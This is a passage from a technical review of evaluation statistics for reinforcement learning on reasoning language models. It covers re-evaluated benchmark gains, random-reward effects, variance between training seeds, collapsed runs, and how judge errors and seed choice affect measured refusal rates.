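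Nvidia trained the two Nemotron models from R1-Distill-1.5B with a much longer RL schedule, and they beat it by 14.5 and 20.6 points. If a single test has a standard deviation of about 5 points, the standard error of these differences is only a little over 1 point. Hochlehnert and colleagues had concluded that most RL-trained versions of the distilled model brought no meaningful improvement and that reliable recipes were still lacking. The first conclusion holds for the models they tested, but the Nemotron results show that RL on a distilled model can produce large gains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a paper from October 2026, also describes the gains from RL as substantial and treats the open question as whether RL teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones.

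Some re-evaluations produced higher scores than the published ones. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6% for DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, compared with the published 50.0%. For the first Nemotron model, their score was 8.7 points below the published figure on one test and 6.4 points above it on another. They caution that some of these gaps reflect different scoring methods, since some teams score one answer per question and others average over many.

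### Understated baselines and random rewards

A gain can also look too large because a paper reports too low a score for the model before RL training. In a 2025 blog post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared these baseline scores in seven widely shared RL papers with official figures or with standardized results from Hochlehnert and colleagues, including Prabhu. In most of the papers, the baselines were low enough to leave the size of the improvement unclear. In several, the trained model scored below the official or standardized baseline.

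The re-evaluations included a surprising result from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). This group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. With that baseline, the gain falls to 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for correct ones. But this calculation combines scores from two test setups, and a setup that gives the untrained model 15 more points might also give the trained model more. Settling the question requires testing both models in the same setup.

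In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues replied that their findings held across several prompts. They also reported that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH500 score 19.4 points above its score with Qwen's default prompt. This supports part of the criticism. If the starting score was the same 49.4%, the placeholder text brought the untrained model to about 69%, a gain nearly as large as the one from training on random rewards. Much of that training gain may therefore come from a change in how the model responds to the test format.

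Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can help. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while it reasons, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with any of the uninformative or wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. This shift alone is too small to explain the result, because a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same.

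A later version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented at ICML 2026, attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen behaviors the model already has even when the reward is uninformative. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues demonstrated a similar bias in the much simpler problem of choosing between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted toward the option the starting model was already more likely to choose, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as theory predicts.

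Another possible explanation is that the model saw the test questions during pretraining. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, and it still produced the right answer 58% of the time. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, it never did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave stable improvement. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 also support this explanation, since rewards other than those for correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, also cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and describes the cause as unresolved.

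The dispute affects comparisons across model sizes because the effect of random rewards may depend on size. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit, perhaps because they retain less from pretraining. Mathematics scores could therefore improve more in larger models even if no model learned anything from the reward. A team could check this by training models of two or three sizes with random rewards.

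The choice of baseline can matter even more for behavior that the reward does not cover. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered. The chat version of Qwen2.5-14B left 1,136 unanswered, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 102, and an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 103. The RL-trained model seems to have almost stopped declining to answer if the baseline is the chat model, but shows almost no change if the baseline is the imitation-trained model. These are single counts without error bars, and declining a factual question is different from refusing a harmful request. Still, a study that compares RL-trained models with chat models at several sizes could wrongly attribute to RL a change that happened at another stage of training.

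### Why a vanished gain says nothing about training seeds

The misreading of these retests has a simple form:

1. A team reported that RL raised a model's score.
2. Another team tested the model again and found no gain.
3. Therefore, reasoning RL gives different results with different training seeds.

A difference between the original and re-evaluated scores could reflect training-seed variance only if the second team had trained a new model with a new seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded the parameters that the original team had released, as did Tu and colleagues. The training seed was therefore the same in both tests, and any change in the score must come from the testing or reporting.

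Evaluation seeds alone are also unlikely to explain the gap for Open-RS3. The published 46.7% is 17 points above the retested average, or 3.7 standard deviations of a single test, so one test would almost never score that high by chance. Differences in setup probably contributed, and the original team may also have selected a high score from many tests.

A gain that disappears on re-evaluation is compatible with any amount of variance between training runs. If the released Open-RS3 model has a true score near 30%, new training seeds for the same recipe might all give models near 30%, or they might give models anywhere from 20% to 40%. Retesting the released model would produce the same results in both cases, even with a thousand evaluation seeds.

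The same limit applies to gains that survive. DeepScaleR's 3.2 standard errors support the claim that the released model beats its starting point on AIME 2024. The claim that its recipe would do so again is broader, and the standard error then has to include the variation between training runs. If that variation had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would rise from 2.6 to

$$\sqrt{2.6^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.6$$

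and the gain would be only 1.5 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it would still be 3.0. The retest can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because it includes only one run of the recipe.

The spread in scores among the different RL-trained models can't be used to estimate seed-to-seed variance. Their AIME 2024 averages range from 24.4% to 37.0%, but the teams used different training problems, rewards and schedules, and the effects of those differences can't be separated from any effect of the seed.

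*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says of its own tests of published models that "these deviations do not characterise training variance." Retests are still much more common than repeated training, and an obvious reason is that they need less compute. Tu and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours to test their entire collection, less than a quarter of what Khatri and colleagues used for some single training runs. Measuring the effect of the training seed requires several runs of one recipe from one base model, and repeated tests of at least one finished model to estimate evaluation noise. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) comes close to this design, with three nearly identical RL runs and a second test of one of the resulting models.

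## Variation between training runs that differ only in their seed

Few groups have published repeated training runs for reasoning RL. In these runs, a model's average score over several tests usually has a standard deviation of less than 1 point between runs. Scores on single tests vary more, in one case by over 4 points. Most of these figures come from only three runs and include some evaluation noise.

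### How two runs drift apart

Two runs that share everything except the seed separate in a loop:

1. Different seeds lead the two runs to collect different answers from the first step.
2. Those answers determine which questions give a signal, since a group that is all right or all wrong gives none.
3. The update makes whatever earned reward in that run more likely.
4. The updated model writes the next answers, so each run now trains on text from a slightly different model.

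Suppose a model solves a hard question 5% of the time and writes eight answers per group. All eight are wrong in 66% of groups, and those groups give no training signal. If two runs each sample one group of answers to the question, there is a 45% chance that exactly one of them gets a signal. If the update then raises that run's success rate to 8%, it has a 49% chance of a signal the next time the question comes up, compared with 34% for the other run.

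The same loop affects how a model solves problems. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) point out in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* that under GRPO a solution method receives credit in proportion to how often the model samples it. If four of eight answers are right by algebra, one is right by geometry and three are wrong, algebra gets four times as much total credit as geometry. If all eight are right, six by algebra and two by geometry, no answer gets a signal. The reward is the same for both methods, so nothing corrects a run that drifts toward algebra by chance.

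Luck matters most early in training and for weak models. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with groups of eight answers. In the first third of training, 7.1% of the 1.5B model's groups contained no correct answer, compared with 1.3% of the 7B model's. By the last third, the shares had fallen to 0.9% and 0.1%.

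Some training recipes make chance differences between runs permanent. Khatri and colleagues remove a question from all later passes through the data once the model has answered it correctly at least 90% of the time. With 16 answers per question, this happens after the first pass if at least 15 are correct. A model with a true success rate of 88% on a question would stop training on it at that point in 41% of runs and continue in the rest.

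The reward limits how much mathematics scores drift between seeds, because a run that misses a learning signal on one question can make up for it on later ones. The reward does not correct drift in refusals in this way.

### Rounding errors and mismatched software

Rounding differences can make two runs diverge even when they share a seed, because a single changed token can alter an answer and its reward. A team that repeats a run with the same seed on ordinary hardware may therefore measure some of the variation seen between seeds.

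Reasoning RL has a further numerical problem because it usually uses two separate programs. One generates answers quickly, and the other computes the updates. GRPO compares the probabilities that the two programs assign to each token:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability according to the training program}}{\text{probability according to the generating program}}$$

If both programs hold the same parameters, this ratio should be exactly 1. But they do their arithmetic differently, so one might compute a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.49. The update then treats the model as having changed when it has not.

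When Khatri and colleagues switched the final layer of both programs to 32-bit precision, the estimated ceiling of an 8B model's accuracy rose from 52% to 61%. The switch made little difference for the 8B model in their finished recipe, which also has a different loss function and other changes.

This kind of mismatch affects every run that uses the same software, so repeating a run with new seeds will not reveal it. In a comparison across model sizes, if the larger models need a different setup, the mismatch could look like an effect of size.

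### Runs that collapse

Sometimes a run fails outright. The starting recipe of Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were cut off at the length limit. With the precision fix, training stayed stable until about 6,000 GPU-hours. The paper also describes other algorithms that stop improving early or get worse with further training.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, describe such failures in a related method without rewards, in which a frozen copy of the model sees the solution and guides the model being trained, which does not. Some models declined gradually during training and wrote longer and longer answers. Others collapsed, losing much of their accuracy and producing endless repetition, corrupted text or answers that never ended. Measurements taken during training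 could identify collapse, but they did not predict how well models that did not collapse would score. Training could look numerically stable while accuracy fell.

If only some seeds lead to collapse, the distribution of scores has two peaks instead of one. Suppose 80% of runs end near an accuracy of 74% and the other 20% collapse to 30%. The mean is 65%, which is not close to any run's score, and the standard deviation is about 18 points. A team that trains three models has a 51% chance of seeing no collapse, and would then report a standard deviation of perhaps 2 points. Another team using the same recipe that sees one collapse in three runs would report about 25 points.

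It is therefore better to report how many runs collapsed and to give the spread of the remaining runs separately. Even then, three successful runs are weak evidence about the risk of collapse, because a recipe that collapsed 60% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in 16 attempts. The published spread will also be too small if a team discards a failed run and starts again with a new seed. Collapse can also raise a safety score if the judge counts nonsense as harmless.

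### Removing evaluation noise from the spread

Evaluation noise is independent of the training run's own deviation, so the two variances add up. To estimate the training-run variance, a team subtracts the evaluation variance from the variance it observed:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = s^2_{\text{observed}} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{m}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}$ is the variance of a single test of one finished model, and $m$ is the number of tests averaged for each run.

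In the invented ladder, the refusal rates from the five runs of the 7B model had a variance of 7.5. Suppose the test had 300 requests and the team sampled one answer to each. With an average of 73% and the U-shaped distribution that Wang found for correctness, the sampling variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{300} \approx 0.00033$$

or 3.3 when the scores are in percentage points. The estimated training-run variance is then 7.5 − 3.3 = 4.2. Its square root is 2.0 points, compared with the 2.7 points observed. The choice of requests does not enter the calculation, because all five runs face the same ones. The result therefore describes the spread on these 300 requests.

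The estimate is still very uncertain. Subtracting 3.3 from both ends of the 95% confidence interval for the observed variance gives a training-run standard deviation between zero and 7.7 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the data are too noisy to detect any effect of the training seed.

Ten answers per request would reduce the evaluation variance from 3.3 to 0.33. The correction would then be almost unnecessary, but the number of training runs would still limit the precision.

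### Measured spreads

Fu and colleagues compared GRPO with their own variant of it, using three seeds for each method and model. Cao and colleagues did the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a variant that gives more credit to rare solution methods. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a second training signal to train a 3B model to answer factual questions using a search engine. The table gives standard deviations between training runs, in percentage points, before any correction for evaluation noise.

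| Study and recipe | Model | Runs | Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3 | Average of six mathematics tests | 48.4 | 0.46 |
| Fu and colleagues, GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | Average of six mathematics tests | 58.9 | 0.44 |
| Ma and colleagues, SD-Search | Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | Average of seven question-answering tests | 42.8 | 0.8 |
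| Cao and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 | AIME, up to 64 answers per problem | 30.4 | 0.2 |
| Cao and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 | AIME, up to 256 answers per problem | 38.5 | 1.2 |

Jiang and colleagues' four-seed experiments on 1.5B models gave similar figures, mostly between 0.4 and 1.0 points when they sampled the answers.

Evaluation noise could explain much of the spread that Fu and colleagues report. They sampled 32 answers to every problem, but three of their six tests have only 30 or 40 problems. Sampling noise from those three could contribute up to 0.4 points to the six-test average, or about 0.28 with the U-shaped distribution. Subtracting the smaller figure leaves a training-run standard deviation of roughly 0.36 points for the 1.5B model and 0.33 for the 7B model.

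Cao and colleagues' AIME scores average the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right over values of $k$ up to 64 or 256, so they differ from ordinary accuracy. For large $k$, the score depends on problems that the model almost never solves. If the model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, a set of 256 answers has only a 63% chance of including a right one. This may partly explain why the spread was so much larger when $k$ went up to 256.

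Their results for the higher limit also show how a single seed can affect a comparison between methods.

| Training seed | GRPO | Variant with extra credit for rare solutions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37.58 | 39.48 | 1.90 |
| 42 | 39.89 | 42.75 | 2.86 |
| 123 | 38.03 | 38.66 | 0.63 |

The main results use seed 42, which is the default in the paper's setup and happens to give the highest score for both methods. The variant's gain is 2.86 points with that seed and averages 1.80 points over all three seeds. A 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from −1.0 to 4.6 points, so three seeds are too few to establish that the variant is better. The paper also reports a significance test that favors the variant (p = 0.049), but the test compares the two models problem by problem for one training run of each method, so it does not account for variation between runs.

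The two methods' scores rose and fell together across seeds in this experiment, possibly because runs with the same seed see the questions in the same order and some orders are better than others. The gains Fu and colleagues report were also very consistent across the three seeds, at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for 1.5B and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 for 7B. But three pairs of runs can easily agree this well by chance. If the same question orders were good or bad for models of every size, a team could remove some noise from a ladder of model sizes by using the same seeds throughout. Neither study tested this, because both runs in each pair started from the same base model.

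### Why averages look stable and small tests do not

Ma and colleagues report the spread between their five runs on each test. The last column below shows the most that sampling noise could contribute to that spread if the model answered each question once, at random.

| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Maximum sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
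| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| NQ | 3,610 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

They attribute the pattern to the size of the tests and to randomness in RL training. Bamboogle is small enough that sampling noise alone could account for its whole spread, but test size does not explain why 2Wiki, with 12,576 questions, has the second-largest spread. Even assuming the maximum sampling noise, variation between training runs on 2Wiki has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which more test questions would not reduce.

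If each run's deviations on the seven tests were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the average would have a standard deviation of 0.54 points. The observed standard deviation is 0.8. Two other recipes that the group also trained with five seeds show the same pattern, with 0.8 observed and 0.55 expected for one, and 0.7 observed and 0.44 expected for the other. A run that does well on one test therefore probably tends to do well on the others, and averaging cannot remove this shared variation.

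A stable average can also hide opposite changes on individual tests. One run might score 2 points higher than another on 2Wiki and 2 points lower on MuSiQue, leaving their averages the same. A single safety score isn't averaged over several tests, so the spread of 0.4 to 0.8 points in these papers is a poor guide to how much that score would vary between seeds.

One of the recipes in that comparison trains the model to imitate worked examples instead of using RL. Its average varied by 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 for RL, which Ma and colleagues describe as consistent with imitation being more stable. Five runs of each are too few to show this, because the true spread under RL could be anywhere from less than half to more than three times the spread under imitation. Figures from imitation training are also not a safe substitute for repeated RL runs, because the model does not generate its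 own training text and the loop described above is absent.

### How little three runs say about the spread

If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation depends only on the number of runs and the measured standard deviation.

| Number of runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × measured value | 6.3 × measured value |
| 5 | 0.60 × measured value | 2.9 × measured value |
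| 10 | 0.69 × measured value | 1.8 × measured value |
| 20 | 0.76 × measured value | 1.5 × measured value |

Fu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.46 points across three runs at 1.5B parameters, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.9 points. Estimates from three runs are more often too low than too high, and 22% of them are less than half the true value. A team that plans its study around such an estimate could easily train too few models.

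With up to 128 answers per problem, Cao and colleagues' three GRPO seeds scored 33.9, 35.0 and 34.0, a standard deviation of 0.6. A fourth GRPO run, which they trained for a separate experiment on the parts of their method, scored 32.6. They advise against comparing the two sets of runs directly, but if the recipe was otherwise the same, including the fourth run would raise the standard deviation to about 1.0.

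Researchers found large differences between seeds in RL well before they applied RL to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were so different that they could have come from different algorithms.

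A team that trains a ladder of models, with three runs at each of seven sizes, can combine all 21 runs into one estimate of the spread if the spread is the same at every size. The 95% interval then narrows to between 0.73 and 1.6 times the measured value. The two largest studies of RL scaling provide only partial evidence on whether the spread is the same at every size.

### One error margin for many recipes

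Khatri and colleagues used repeated runs to decide which differences between recipes to take seriously. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy as training went on:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the accuracy after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

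"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports three training runs of an 8B model with its final recipe, ScaleRL, and fits a curve to each. The estimates of $A$, the pass rate at which the curve levels off, varied by at most ±0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The paper rounds this up to 0.02 and uses it as the error margin on $A$ for every recipe in the study. When one part of ScaleRL was changed at a time, all the values of $A$ fell within this margin. The paper concludes that these changes mainly affect how quickly a model learns.

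Little of the variation in $A$ can come from sampling. Each measurement used 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems, so its sampling error is at most 0.4 points, and the fit combines many measurements. The fitting adds some uncertainty. For the longest run, changing which part of the training was fitted moved the estimated ceiling from 64.5% to 65.5%.

The 2-point margin is too narrow for comparing two recipes with one run each. Suppose the estimates from the three runs were −1.5, 0 and +1.5 points from their mean, a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and two equally good recipes would differ by more than 2 points in about a third of comparisons. The true standard deviation could also be well above 1.5, since three runs give only a rough estimate.

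The margin may also be less suitable for other recipes, because the three repeated runs used the recipe that the group had developed for its stability. The starting recipe, which broke down after 3,500 GPU-hours, may well vary more from seed to seed. This doesn't affect the group's largest claims, such as the rise from 52% to 61% with 32-bit precision, which is more than four times the margin. The group also found it difficult to put an error margin on $B$, which it uses to compare how efficiently recipes learn.

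All three runs used an 8B model, so they cannot show how the spread changes with size. The study's larger model, a version of Llama 4, reached a much higher ceiling than the 8B model, and the difference is too large for a 2-point margin to matter.

### Repeats at every size

Tan and colleagues ran each configuration three times, which is much closer to the design needed for a comparison across model sizes. They trained 63 Qwen2.5 models in all and later applied the same procedure to four Llama 3 models. In an appendix, they report the average standard deviation for each size on 500 held-out mathematics problems.

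The paper does not define "average" here. The scores listed beside the standard deviations are lower than those of the finished models (56.4% versus 60.7% for the 72B base model), so the scores and standard deviations are probably both averages over measurements taken throughout training. The last column below shows the estimated noise from sampling one answer per problem, again using the U-shaped distribution.

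| Model | Score (%) | Standard deviation between repeats | Estimated sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
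| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 45.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

For most of the Qwen2.5 base models in the table, the spread nearly matches the estimated sampling noise. The spread grows between 0.5B and 7B, but so does the sampling noise, because scores move closer to 50%. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which the table leaves out, follow almost the same pattern, with spreads from 0.7 points at 0.5B to 1.4 at 72B. If the group sampled one answer per problem, differences between training runs explain little of the spread. If it sampled more, the sampling noise would be smaller and training would explain more of the spread. The noise estimate is clearly too high for the 32B base model, whose repeats varied less than it predicts.

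Two features of the design may have kept the Qwen2.5 spread low. The problems were sorted by difficulty, so the seed could change their order only slightly. The 500 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the reward trained every run to solve problems of that kind.

For Llama, by contrast, the spread at 8B and 70B exceeds the maximum possible sampling noise (1.9 and 2.2 points, respectively). Subtracting the maximum noise variance still leaves a training-run standard deviation of about 1.7 points at 8B and 3.6 at 70B. The increase with size could be real, but a single weak run could also have caused it. If one of the three 70B runs had trailed the other two by about 7 points throughout training, the standard deviation would be 4.2.

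The paper emphasizes that its fitted curves explain more than 99% of the variation in the data (an R² above 0.99). This is a poor measure of the spread between repeats, because the scores cover such a wide range. The seven Qwen2.5 base models in the table score from 6% to 56%, so errors of almost 2 points around a fitted curve would still give an R² of 0.99. In the invented ladder, where refusals rise from 70% to 78%, errors of the same size would give an R² of about 0.5.

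Even the fitted quantities are uncertain, despite their high R². Tan and colleagues estimate the model size at which learning efficiency reaches half its upper limit. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, their estimate is 17.3 billion parameters when they fit to the early part of each model's training, and 28.3 billion when they fit to the smaller models to predict the 72B model, although both fits have an R² of at least 0.995.

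### Whether larger models vary less

None of these studies shows that the spread between seeds shrinks as models get larger. Fu and colleagues found almost the same standard deviation at 1.5B and 7B, but they had only three runs at each size, so the true spread at 1.5B could be anywhere from a sixth of the spread at 7B to six times as large. Tan and colleagues found no clear change beyond sampling noise in one model family and a spread that grows with size in the other.

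Seed-to-seed variance could plausibly shrink or grow with model size. Small models get more groups without a correct answer, so their progress depends more on chance. Large models may be less stable if a team keeps the settings used for small ones, as Tan and colleagues did when they used one learning rate from 0.5B to 72B. A scaling study that repeats runs only for its smallest models could therefore misjudge the noise at the largest sizes, where a single run has the most influence on the estimated trend.

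## How much safety scores move from seed to seed

Nearly all measurements of seed-to-seed variation in reasoning RL are of scores that the training rewards. Refusal rates, which the training does not reward, may vary more between seeds than mathematics accuracy, but this is still a hypothesis. The few published safety scores from repeated training runs have standard deviations ranging from well under 1 point to about 9 points. Most of these scores come from supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers.

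### Why refusals might vary more than mathematics scores

The argument has three premises:

1. Runs of one recipe with different seeds finish with nearly the same reward.
2. The reward does not limit how refusals can change.
3. Training changes refusals anyway, and by different amounts in different runs.

If all three hold, reasoning RL is underspecified, meaning it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in other situations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, before reasoning RL existed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, cite that work for the finding that runs differing only in seed can reach nearly the same accuracy yet disagree on individual predictions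 and on measured biases. This finding makes the argument plausible for refusals but does not test it.

The small spreads in average mathematics scores support the first premise. So do the three GRPO runs by Cao and colleagues, whose single-answer accuracy on AIME problems was 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%.

The second premise is mostly true. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model could help preserve refusals, but training computes it only on answers to the training questions. A model can therefore stay close to the reference model on algebra and still drift from it on requests for instructions for making weapons.

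The third premise is the uncertain one. Reasoning can certainly affect safety scores. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested models on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1. On questions about deception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35 and the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91. DeepSeek trained the distilled model by imitation and from a different starting model, so this gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters. Its deception score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it.

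These gaps show that safety scores can change, but only repeated runs can show whether they change by different amounts in different runs. If reasoning RL lowered refusals by 10 points in every run, the average would fall and the spread between runs would stay the same. If mathematics training hardly affected refusals, every run would keep roughly the refusal rate of its starting model, and refusals would vary less than mathematics scores.

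### Why many changed answers can leave the average steady

Even a finished model can refuse a harmful prompt on one run and comply on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five evaluation seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers.

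These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of 20 answers gets a different label. They don't measure how much a refusal rate would change from one test to the next. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 answers will not be a refusal. Sampling more answers per prompt therefore raises the percentage, even though it makes the average refusal rate more precise.

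Changes on different prompts also tend to cancel out. Suppose a quarter of the 876 prompts are borderline, the model refuses each of these half the time, and it always does the same thing on the rest. In a test with one answer per prompt, the model will refuse about 110 of the 219 borderline prompts. Which ones it refuses will vary from test to test, but the overall refusal rate will have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

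Changing the training seed can affect the refusal rate much more than retesting does because it can move many prompts in the same direction. If another run produced a model that refused the same 219 prompts 60% of the time instead of 50%, the refusal rate would rise by 2.5 points, or about three times the standard deviation from retesting. Larsen tested only one version of each model, so the study can't show how often this happens, but its results suggest that copyright requests would be more likely to shift than self-harm requests. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label), compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. A safety test with many borderline requests may therefore vary more between training seeds than one with mostly clear-cut requests.

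The percentages also depend on how responses are labeled and sampled. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average share of prompts with changed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%. When the temperature stayed at 1.0 and only the seed changed, 13% to 24% of prompts changed labels, depending on the model. Even with greedy decoding, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

### How judge errors can look like an effect of size

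Larsen had two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers from two of the tested models. They agreed on 89.1% of them. This sounds high, but both judges labeled most answers as refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} \approx 0.62$$

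Human judgments of refusals aren't necessarily more consistent. In the study by Chang and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labeled 1,200 answers, and their kappa was 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

When Larsen's two judges disagreed, usually only Llama labeled the answer a refusal (2,520 cases, against 203 where only Claude did). The refusal rate was therefore 87.0% with Llama as the judge and 80.4% with Claude. This 6.6-point difference on identical answers is almost as large as the 8-point rise in the invented size ladder.

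If a judge made the same errors at every model size, they would shift the whole ladder up or down, though they might also flatten or exaggerate a real trend somewhat. Errors that change with size can create a trend where none exists. Let $r$ be the true refusal rate, $a$ the share of refusals that the judge recognizes, and $b$ the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals. The measured rate is

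$$m = ar + b(1-r)$$

Suppose models of every size refuse 70% of requests, and the judge always mistakes 5% of other answers for refusals. It recognizes 98% of refusals from the 32B model but only 90% from the 0.5B model, whose refusals are often clumsy or incomplete. The measured refusal rates are then

$$0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 70.1\%$$

for the 32B model and

$$0.90 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 64.5\%$$

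for the 0.5B model. Refusals seem to rise by 5.6 points with size although the true rate is constant. More training runs and more sampled answers would make this false trend look more convincing, because every run at a given size would have the same bias.

Researchers have not measured how judge errors change as reasoning-trained models get larger, but the errors do differ between models of similar size. Larsen compared the labels that Claude, the judge, gave to identical answers from the same model. The labels differed for 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen2.5-7B, about eight times the rate. Larsen suggests that running the judge at its default temperature probably contributed.

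A team can check for this bias by having people label a sample of answers at each size without knowing which model wrote them. The labels give estimates of $a$ and $b$ for each size, and the corrected refusal rate is

$$r = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

The correction also adds error. If the sample includes 200 refusals from the 0.5B model and the judge labels 90% of them as refusals, the standard error of $a$ is 2.1 points. This alone gives the corrected refusal rate a standard error of about 1.7 points.

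### Supervised training with several seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how safety scores vary between training seeds. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. They trained each model on each collection five times, using different seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then tested the saved models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, using another language model as the judge. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfilled.

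In the most extreme case, the 1B model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through Dolly with the same data and settings. These were the lowest and highest scores across five runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, this 9-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

That figure includes variation from sampling as well as from training, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts and one answer to each, sampling could contribute a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. Subtracting that maximum leaves about 3.3 points from the training runs.

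The 3.3-point estimate is probably too high to be typical, because the 9-point gap was the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and number of passes. If all 20 had the same true spread and were independent, the widest range would usually be about four standard deviations. The total standard deviation would then be about 2.2 points, and as little as 1 point could come from training. The five checkpoints of each run are not independent, so the true figure is probably in between.

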